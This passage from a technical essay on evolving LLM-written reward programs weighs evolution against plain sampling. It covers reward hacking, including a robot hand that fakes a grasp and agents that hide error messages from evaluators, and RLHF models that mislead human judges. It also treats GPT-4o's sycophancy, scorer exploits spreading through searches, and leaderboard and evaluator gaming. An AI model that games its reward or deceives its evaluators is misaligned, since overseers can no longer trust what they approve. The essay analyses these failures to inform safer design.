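The reward-model methods may also have been at a disadvantage. They usually learn from short clips of equal length, but Yu and colleagues gave them whole runs of different lengths because the tasks could end early. They tried padding the runs and cutting them into equal segments, but this didn't work. They also left out SURF's data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. More comparisons didn't always help, as PEBBLE scored 9.36 on the four-legged robot with 1,500 comparisons and 8.54 with 15,000. An exact ratio of the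 human effort each method needs therefore means little.

REvolve's claim to data efficiency has much less support. Hazra and colleagues point out that seven generations need only 1,400 human judgements. They contrast this with Kinetics, a dataset of 650,000 video clips used to train a well-known video classifier. They reason that a reward model for driving would need video as input, and that video models need a lot of data.

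But the Kinetics labels identify the action in each clip, and the classifier has to distinguish hundreds of human activities. Scoring one driving task is a much narrower problem. A reward model for it could start from a network already trained on video, or use the car's speed and position instead of images. The reward models in the ICPL experiments had at most 15,000 comparisons and often did badly, but their budgets are a more relevant guide than the size of Kinetics. Hazra and colleagues didn't train a reward model on their own 1,400 judgements, so they have no direct evidence that REvolve makes better use of them.

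REvolve also reduces the human judgement it needs by using more computation. People need about 23 to 31 hours in total to watch 1,400 pairs of clips, and training the 112 driving policies takes about 5,600 GPU-hours.

### Does evolution add anything to sampling?

Asking GPT-4 for many reward programs and keeping the best is much simpler than evolution. If it works just as well, there is little reason to maintain a population or breed from it.

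Hazra and colleagues tested parts of their evolutionary search on the driving task. Mutation and crossover together did better than crossover alone, which did better than mutation alone. This suggests that combining programs is useful. However, all three versions chose parents by fitness and built on them, and the researchers did not compare them with a search that wrote 112 programs independently and picked the best.

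The original EUREKA keeps the best of its five runs, so one run that settles on a poor design does little damage. Hazra and colleagues instead averaged two runs, which may explain some of REvolve's lead over EUREKA.

Ma and colleagues compared evolution with plain sampling by having GPT-4 write 32 first attempts and comparing the best of them with EUREKA's best after two rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on both of their benchmarks. They didn't compare the full five rounds with 80 sampled attempts. Similarly, in the ICPL experiments, Yu and colleagues trained equal numbers of policies with and without feedback and usually got better results with feedback.

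Oved and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in October 2026 and found a smaller benefit. Three of their five tasks were about running computer systems, such as scheduling transactions, and two were geometry problems, so none involved reward design. They replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods and compared the results with up to 8,000 programs per task that the same language model had written independently.

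They argued that comparing methods by the number of programs gives evolution an unfair advantage. A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and evolutionary prompts get longer as they include more earlier programs. The evolutionary methods used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per new program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling can produce roughly six times as many programs.

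Oved and colleagues compared the methods with equal budgets and removed programs that exploited the scorers. Evolution's advantage was then 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that no three form a small triangle. Good solutions to that problem kept improving with further editing, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was usually almost as good.

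The small margins may understate evolution's advantage. The comparison stopped when the independent programs ran out, and by then sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still making progress. The advantage also depended on the language model. The figures above come from GPT-5 mini, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the average advantage on the three computing tasks was 30%.

The argument about tokens hardly applies to reward design. One driving program needs 50 hours of training on a GPU, so the length of a prompt makes almost no difference to the total compute. Comparing equal numbers of programs, as Ma and colleagues did, is therefore fair. But Oved and colleagues also reported that comparison, and evolution's advantage was still 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations. A population seems to be worth keeping only if repeated improvement helps with the task, and nobody has shown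 that it helps with driving.

### Why generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward programs directly in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, but without human evaluators. Most of their tasks were in small grid worlds where the agent normally gets a reward only for finishing. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Agents succeeded 2% of the time with no extra reward, and an average of 58% of the time with a program that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. The standard deviation between runs with these programs was 47 points, so most of the programs either worked well or hardly worked at all.

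Wang and colleagues identified three types of failure:

- **Reward flooding** happens when small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished only about 5% of the time.
- **Misunderstanding the environment** includes using the wrong number for an action or reading a variable that doesn't exist. These errors disappeared from the programs that Wang and colleagues tested once the prompt described the environment fully.
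- **Weak rewards** are too small to guide the agent. They were rarer and harder to tell apart from ordinary training problems.

The researchers then added a repair loop. After a short training run, the language model received its own program, the success rate and warnings about likely failures, then rewrote the program up to three times. Success on the key-and-door task rose to 98%. On a harder corridor task, it rose from 31% to 87%.

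Much of that improvement came from telling the model about common failures, which doesn't require a loop. When Wang and colleagues removed the warnings and the general advice, leaving the model only the scores, success fell to 69% on the first task and 12% on the second. Restoring the general advice alone raised it to 88% and 71%. They then gave three language models the same advice and a full description of the environment for the first attempt, and tested them on both tasks. Rewriting changed the average success rate by −6 to +16 points, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

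Wang and colleagues also built a small evolutionary search with the same limit of four calls to the language model. It generated two programs, kept the better one, produced two revisions without any warnings about failures, and trained fully on the best program. This search averaged 98% on the key-and-door task and 62% in the corridor, compared with 95% and 47% for the repair loop using the same model and prompt. In a separate test of plain sampling, the best of three independent programs reached 92% and 60%. With ten runs of each method, the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether the repair loop did better or worse than either alternative.

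Wang and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to when selecting reward programs can work. They trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds, then estimated how much of the variation in results came from the programs and how much from the seeds.

| Task | Reward program | Training luck | Everything else, including interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 96% | 0% | 4% |
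| Corridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Robot arm reaching | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| One-legged robot hopping | 7% | 30% | 63% |

On the key-and-door task, an agent that does well almost certainly has a good reward program, so choosing the best agent also chooses the best program. For the hopping robot, a good result is mostly due to factors other than the program, which the next generation won't inherit. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the program's share of the hopping robot's result is 0% to 63%. But REvolve's humanoid has more in common with the hopping robot than with an agent on a grid, and REvolve judges each program by a single training run.

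For the hopping robot, training for longer worked better than redesigning the reward. With the same total number of practice episodes, agents that used the standard reward throughout averaged a return of 882, compared with 525 for those in the original repair loop. Any search that trains dozens of policies should therefore be compared with one policy trained for much longer.

Reliable comparisons would need many more runs than anyone has carried out. In the corridor task, success rates typically had a standard deviation of about 40 points between runs. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 110 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Wang and colleagues were able to do ten runs because their agents train quickly on ordinary processors. Hazra and colleagues stopped at two because of the cost of training.

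## How can a candidate win approval without doing the task well?

Evaluators judge a driving policy by how it looks in clips, so it can win votes it doesn't deserve without any intent to mislead. Suppose one of 16 policies steers very smoothly but ignores cyclists, and no cyclist appears in its clips. Evaluators prefer it, its reward program becomes a parent, and the children may inherit whatever led it to ignore cyclists.

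Undeserved approval has three main sources. An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward program during training and score highly without doing the task. A finished policy can have faults that evaluators can't see. People can also distort the process by voting carelessly or dishonestly, or by entering many candidates and publishing only the best result.

### Some exploits show on video and some don't

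*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a well-known exploit from 2016, in which a simulated boat collected reward in a game by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. They class this as unintended but not misleading, because anyone who watches the boat can see the problem.

Human judges are a good defence against exploits like this. A car that circles a roundabout gets full marks from the five-line reward program but will lose votes. The defence fails when the exploit is invisible on video or looks like success.

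OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI had trained the robot with an early form of RLHF, in which people compared clips only one or two seconds long (Christiano et al., *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Their choices were turned into the robot's reward, so when they misjudged the hand's depth, the reward included that mistake.

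REvolve doesn't train policies on the human votes, so a policy can't learn from them to merely look successful on video. A reward program could still produce this behavior by accident, for instance by rewarding a hand for hovering near the object. If the hand looks like it is grasping the object, evaluators will vote for the policy, and the search will derive new reward programs from the one that trained it.

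OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. But somebody had to notice the false grasp first, and the lines help only with mistakes about depth.

### What a 40-second clip leaves out

Suppose two driving policies look identical in a 40-second clip, but one crashes about once an hour. A clip covers one-ninetieth of an hour, so it has about a 1% chance of showing a crash. If the policy appears in 25 comparisons with a new clip each time, there is about a 24% chance that at least one clip shows a crash. Evaluators would need about three hours of footage of this policy to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash, but at REvolve's rate they get at most about 17 minutes.

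Even a crash that does appear in a clip may have little effect on the policy's rating. If the policy would otherwise win half of its 25 comparisons, losing one more lowers its rating by about 28 points. A slightly jerky turn could lower it by the same amount, because a vote doesn't record how bad the losing clip was.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of judging from partial evidence. The evaluator sees only part of a run, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. For a whole run s, the main quantities are:

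```
G(s)       the true value of the run
G_obs(s)   the average value of all the runs that the evaluator
           thinks could lie behind what they saw
E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))     overestimation
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))     underestimation
```

Suppose an hour of driving earns 10 points, a smooth ride adds 1 point, and a crash subtracts 100. Of the two cars, the one with the smoother ride crashes. Evaluators who see a clip without a crash assume that there was no crash in the rest of the hour.

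| | Careful car | Smooth car that crashes |
|---|---|---|
| True value of an hour | 10 | −89 |
| Value as it looks | 10 | 11 |
| Overestimation | 0 | 100 |
| Underestimation | 0 | 0 |

The smooth car will win slightly more votes than the careful one. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy looks better on average than a reference policy and evaluators also overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

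A second pattern, called overjustification, occurs when evaluators underestimate a policy less than the reference policy, but it does the task worse. For example, a car whose sensors detect that a side road is empty might drive past without slowing. Evaluators can't see the sensor data, so they mark the car down as careless. A rival that brakes at every empty junction looks attentive and wins, though the braking only wastes time.

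Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF settles on the wrong policy because evaluators see too little, that policy must show at least one of these patterns. For every run, G_obs − G equals overestimation minus underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻). If one policy looks better than another on average but is worse, its average G_obs − G must be larger, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation on average. The proof only compares the averages of two policies, so it also applies to a vote between two evolved candidates.

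They also trained agents in a toy version of a software task. An assistant had to install two packages, and the evaluator saw only a log. The assistant could add an instruction that suppressed error messages. It learned to do this if the evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of a log with no messages, and its behavior changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

An evaluator who distrusts clean clips still can't tell the two cars apart, because the clips look the same, so they will mark both cars down equally.

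One possible remedy is to model what evaluators believe about the parts they can't see. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, this led to the best policy in three cases where standard RLHF had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method requires knowing the evaluators' beliefs exactly. Even then, it may not be enough when different runs look the same, because votes reveal only the runs' average value under the evaluator's belief, and more votes can't separate them.

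Watching three hours of footage for each of 16 policies would take 48 hours per generation. It would be more practical to run each policy in the simulator for many hours and count the crashes automatically, which takes extra computation but no human time. However, automatic counts cover only the faults that somebody thought to count, and the designers would have to decide how many votes a crash is worth. That would bring back part of the hand-written fitness formula that human judges were supposed to replace.

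### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen and colleagues measured how much approval of a language model's answers can differ from their correctness. They trained models on two tasks with known answers. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for that answer, and the other was to write a program to solve a problem.

They then asked people to judge answers produced before and after RLHF to 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten who judged programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

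RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
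| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But the wrong programs were now harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

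*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. It examined the code and found that passages in the reading task had been cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to be persuasive even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

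Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. Some of the original effect therefore came from the older model or other details of the setup. They also found milder cuts in the programming task, affecting roughly a third of the problems.

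The original team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally supply the text that a question is about. But the disputed condition fairly describes someone judging an hour of driving from 40 seconds of video. The 72% may be the most useful result for evolved reward programs, because correct answers became a good way to earn approval once the judge could check them against the passage.

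### OpenAI withdraws an update that users liked

ChatGPT had a similar problem in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to the GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

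The tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the model three days later.

OpenAI concedes that its tests won't catch everything, but it has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let expert concerns block a release even when the metrics are good. REvolve has no such veto. If one evaluator in ten notices something wrong with the leading car, they still get the same 20 votes as everyone else.

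The robot hand, the language models in the Wen study and GPT-4o all learned from a reward that represented approval, so training pushed them directly towards whatever pleased the judge. In REvolve, training pushes the policy towards whatever the code rewards, and judges only choose between finished candidates. The pressure to please them is much weaker, so the percentages from Wen and colleagues are a poor guide to how often evolved policies would fool people. But REvolve shares the basic weakness, because judges can't favour the better candidate on a point they can't check.

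### One exploit can take over a search

A single exploit can greatly distort a search. In Oved and colleagues' comparison of evolution with independent sampling, one task was to schedule 300 transactions so that a computer system handled them as fast as possible. The best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only three of the transactions, which the scorer accepted.

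Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs from both sides and counted the transactions each one scheduled. Among programs that scheduled all 300, AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and a second method's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. A third method's advantage stayed at 1.04 because all of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

The exploit ranked first in only three of 120 runs, but researchers usually report the best of many runs. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending with an exploit ranked first, the best program from 40 runs has a 64% chance of being an exploit, provided that the exploit outscores every honest program. Selection also spreads the exploit within a run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

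Rerunning a program doesn't always reveal an exploit. In a task about sending data cheaply across a network, some programs gave the simulator false information about the network, which it used to calculate their costs. A second run therefore gave the same low cost. Oved and colleagues found the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

The two geometry tasks had no exploits, because their scorers checked that each answer was valid. Exploits also depend on the language model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

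These scorers were automatic, so the results apply most directly to EUREKA and REvolve Auto, which also use formulas for fitness. A person seeing a schedule with three transactions would probably reject it at once. But a fault that people can't see would spread through a population of reward programs in the same way, from parent to child.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate AI agent reads the code of every program that passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs that the agent flags as exploits can't become parents of new candidates.

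An agent like this could also read reward programs, and might notice that a car can earn the maximum reward by circling a roundabout. It would be less useful against faults that appear only after training, since the code of a program that leads to one crash an hour may look sensible. It might also reject a strange program that works well, which is the kind of program an evolutionary search is meant to find.

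### Entering many candidates and publishing one

People can also win approval for a candidate by exploiting the rules of the vote. The best-documented dispute about this involves Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to produce a ranking, which companies advertise.

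*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To see how much luck could affect a score, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

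The site's organisers disputed much of this in Arena's *Our response*. They pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. They also rejected a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points to a company's best score, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores that produced this figure. Singh, Nan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this gain, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. The organisers estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

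A rough calculation supports the organisers' view of luck. With 3,000 votes, the formula used earlier for REvolve gives a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. But with REvolve's 25 comparisons per policy, the luckiest of ten identical policies would score more than 100 points too high.

Luck is only part of the problem. A technical note linked from the organisers' reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates lucky scores from real differences between versions, and argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best version. This is reasonable if voters' preferences are the right standard, but if voters tend to favour flattery or long answers, testing 27 versions is an efficient way to find the one that best exploits that bias.

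Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers then added the publicly available version of the model to the site. They also promised that if a company tests more than ten versions at once, they will mark its scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because of a preference the new voters share.

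Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend publishing the score of every version tested and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Willison also criticised the organisers' first reply for not addressing the hiding of lower scores.

A team that evolves reward programs could do the same thing without breaking any rule. It could run the whole search ten times, have people judge all ten winners, and publish the best. Announcing the number of runs in advance and reporting every result would prevent this, but outsiders would still have to trust the team's count because they can't see unreported runs. The compute needed for training offers some protection for now, since each REvolve run on the driving task takes thousands of GPU-hours.

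### Careless and dishonest evaluators

To allow for careless votes, Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious. Their contractors usually took three to five seconds per comparison. In the video game Q*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to follow.

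Random votes shrink the differences between ratings but on average keep the candidates in the right order. Some careless evaluators follow a fixed rule instead. Always picking the clip on the left does little harm if the computer shuffles the sides. But an evaluator who always picks the faster car, because speed is easy to see, adds a bias that more comparisons by the same person won't remove.

A dishonest evaluator could try to promote one particular policy. Suppose the policy is average, so that it would normally win half of its 25 comparisons, and that one evaluator in ten always votes for it. The result depends heavily on who chooses the pairs:

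| Who votes for the favoured policy | Its expected share of wins | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator in ten, with randomly assigned pairs | 55% | 35 points |
| Three evaluators in ten, with randomly assigned pairs | 65% | 108 points |
| One evaluator in ten, who picks the policy for all 20 of their pairs | 74% | 177 points |

Random assignment is therefore an easy and effective protection against a lone cheat. The remaining 35 points are half the standard error of a rating, so nobody could detect the cheating from the ratings alone. Random assignment gives much less protection against a group of cheats. Hiding the policies' names helps only until evaluators recognise the policies by how they drive.

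Organisers can also repeat some pairs to see whether an evaluator gives the same answer, or include pairs with an obvious answer, such as a safe drive and a crash. These checks catch careless evaluators, but a dishonest one can answer them correctly and cheat on the rest.

Removing evaluators who often disagree with the majority is riskier. If nine people like how smoothly a car drives and the tenth notices that it never checks for traffic at junctions, the tenth looks like the worst evaluator when judged by agreement. OpenAI's expert testers were in much the same position when most users liked the new model. It would be better to ask dissenting evaluators for their reasons before discarding their votes.

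### Comments can point the search the wrong way

Voting only lets evaluators choose between candidates, but they can use comments to tell GPT-4 what to change. Suppose they complain that a car hesitates at junctions, and GPT-4 responds by weakening the reward term that makes it slow down near side roads. In the next round of clips, the new car no longer hesitates and wins its comparisons. It also hits crossing traffic about once an hour, but almost none of the clips show these collisions.

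Everyone in this example gives honest feedback. The votes were supposed to catch edits based on bad comments, but the voters confirm the mistake because they see no more of the driving than the commenters did. Comments and votes check each other only if they are based on different evidence. Giving GPT-4 the crash counts from long simulated runs along with the comments would help here too.

Free text gives a dishonest evaluator more power than checkboxes do. In the version of EUREKA with written critiques, one person's words go straight into the prompt, and that person could ask for any behaviour. REvolve's checkboxes restrict people to the complaints that its designers expected. The system could also pass on a complaint only when several evaluators tick the same box, but this would filter out complaints about rare faults that only one person spotted.

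Designers could also stop GPT-4 from editing certain terms, such as the collision penalty. This would protect those terms only partly, because other lines of the program can cancel a term without editing it. In REvolve's winning driving program, for example, the limit on the total reward largely cancels the collision penalty.

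## What can the search guarantee about the behaviour it produces?

Theory guarantees very little about a policy that comes out of an evolutionary search. The best-known theorem on such searches covers only the score they reach given unlimited time, not the policy's behaviour. Theorems about reward functions mostly show how easily training on one can go wrong.

Testing the finished policy gives a more useful guarantee. If a car gets through 300 independent test clips without a failure, its designers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of clips recorded under the same conditions.

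### Given unlimited time, the search finds the top score

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, studied a simple algorithm that evolves strings of zeros and ones. In each generation, crossover mixes the strings, mutation flips each bit with a small fixed probability, and selection picks survivors with probability proportional to their fitness. This algorithm never settles on the best string, because it keeps finding and losing it. But if the algorithm also stores the best string found so far, the probability that the stored string is the best possible approaches 1 as the number of generations grows.

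The proof depends on mutation being able to turn any string into any other. Suppose a string has 100 bits, each flips with probability 0.01, and ten particular bits have to change. The chance that one mutation changes exactly those ten is:

```
0.01^10 × 0.99^90 ≈ 4 × 10^−21
```

If an event has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of happening in every generation, it eventually happens, and the store then keeps the result. A real search usually gets there much faster by improving in small steps, but the theorem gives no upper limit on how long it will take.

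In the 1994 proof, the stored string takes no part in breeding. *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* (Rudolph, 1996) gives conditions for convergence when the best candidates survive selection and when the candidates are not strings or numbers, which could include programs. The same reasoning applies to a search that writes random programs forever and keeps the best one, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer evolution to random sampling.

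REvolve's database never removes a program, so the search meets the theorem's condition of keeping the best candidate. It fits the other conditions poorly. The theorem requires each candidate to have a fixed fitness, but REvolve's ratings are noisy and change with later comparisons, and training with the same reward program again gives a different policy. The theorem also assumes the search runs forever, but REvolve stops after 112 programs.

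Mutation by a language model can also bias the search. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes such mutation as drawing on learned proposals rather than random changes. According to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), this strongly biases a search towards refining what it already has. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes repeated observations that these edits push programs towards particular structures.

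A model that picks its words at random gives almost every program a tiny probability, so the theorem's condition may technically hold. In practice, a program unlike those GPT-4 tends to write for the prompt will not turn up in 112 attempts.

Even if every condition held, the theorem would guarantee only that the search eventually finds the program with the highest measured fitness. If evaluators overrate smooth driving, that will be the program that best exploits their bias.

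### A winning program may need its own learner

REvolve tests each program with one learning algorithm, one group of settings and one simulated city. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how reward functions perform when the learner changes. They call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative with the learners used to choose it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of learners.

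Their test was a version of the hunger and thirst task, in which an agent on a small grid tries to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, with ten agents per setting, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the functions again.

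The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For two reward functions picked at random, the two rankings would agree on which was better about 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Changing the whole learning algorithm gave similar results for 107 expert-written rewards. Four of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations slightly below zero, and the highest correlation was 0.25.

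Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since an average over ten agents can be quite inaccurate. But the largest differences held up when Booth and colleagues repeated the experiments. Over 1,000 further runs per setting, agents trained with one reward function spent about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

Another reward program averaged 232,055 with the learning algorithm DDQN but only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as one would expect when retesting the most extreme case, but it was still large.

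Experts made the same mistake when designing rewards by hand. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

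These results come from one small task, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, so the correlations may be higher for driving. If designers use the exact policy that the search produced, overfitting to the learner does them no direct harm. But it matters when somebody reuses the reward program with a newer algorithm, a longer training run or a better vision network, because the program's high rating is then weak evidence that it will work again.

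### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

One kind of reward term does come with a proof. Suppose the designers already have a reward that expresses the goal exactly, such as one point for arriving, but the agent reaches the goal too rarely to learn from it. They can add smaller rewards along the way, which is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra rewards of the following form never change which policies are optimal:

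```
F(s, s') = γ × Φ(s') − Φ(s)
```

Here s is the state before a step, s' is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. Φ, called the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number. The form works because the extra rewards cancel. Over a run of T steps, their discounted total is:

```
γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)
```

The discounted extra rewards add up to a term for the latest state minus a term for the first. The agent can't affect the first state. The latest state's term shrinks to zero over an endless run, and in a run that ends, designers can remove it by setting Φ to zero at every ending. The agent therefore gains nothing overall by wandering to collect the extra reward.

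Suppose Φ is the negative of the distance to the destination in metres, with no discounting. A car that drives 10 metres closer gains 10 points and loses them again if it drives back. If the program instead gives a point for each metre closer and subtracts nothing for driving away, the car gains 10 points on every round trip and can repeat it forever. In a real example from Klassen's course slides (2016), a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained learned to ride in circles.

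Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Unless the designers know more about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward can make a bad policy optimal, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

Language models don't usually write terms in this form. Wang and colleagues point out that their generated rewards have no such guarantee. An agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for picking up a key, but the bonus can still change which route is best. A bonus on every step can give an agent more reward for continuing than for finishing. REvolve's driving programs reward speed, distance and smoothness on every step, although this does less harm in a task where the goal is to keep driving for all 1,000 steps.

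A search could keep the guarantee by asking the language model to write only Φ and computing the difference automatically. That might be a good idea for a task like finding a key and opening a door, but it wouldn't help much with driving. The guarantee only preserves the goal expressed by the original reward, and REvolve uses human judges because nobody has a reward that expresses good driving. The proof also covers only optimal policies, which training often doesn't reach.

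### Almost any substitute for the true goal can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on one reward function, the proxy, in place of the true one. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

```
proxy value of A > proxy value of B
true value of A  < true value of B
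```

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, though the true values are 1 and 2.

If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher than another on this proxy is at least as good under the true reward.

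That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else, so it scores 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Policy B cleans only the kitchen, every day, and scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks A higher, although B is worth ten times as much.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward can be hacked. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't remove the problem.

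This is because a policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. If two such linear functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

If the policies are instead limited to a finite list, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one straight line. But even when a safe proxy exists, GPT-4 may not have written it.

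### What this means for code that people have chosen

The theorem applies to a reward program in the inner loop, regardless of who wrote the proxy or how people chose it. But it assumes that the true standard is also a sum of single-step rewards. People's idea of a good drive may depend on the whole trip, and there is no reason to expect a one-line speed term to match that any better.

The theorem has much less bearing on the outer loop. REvolve's evaluators compare a finite list of policies and judge the driving rather than the reward. A hackable reward program can still produce a good driver, because training may never reach the behaviour that the program overrates.

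Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair doesn't always lead to hacking. They concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts excellent behaviour with a low proxy score even if no agent would ever discover it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly, counting it only when a policy trained on the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than some base policy such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for rewards corrected by its method. This is a sensible minimum for a car, but it guarantees only that the car does no worse than the base policy.

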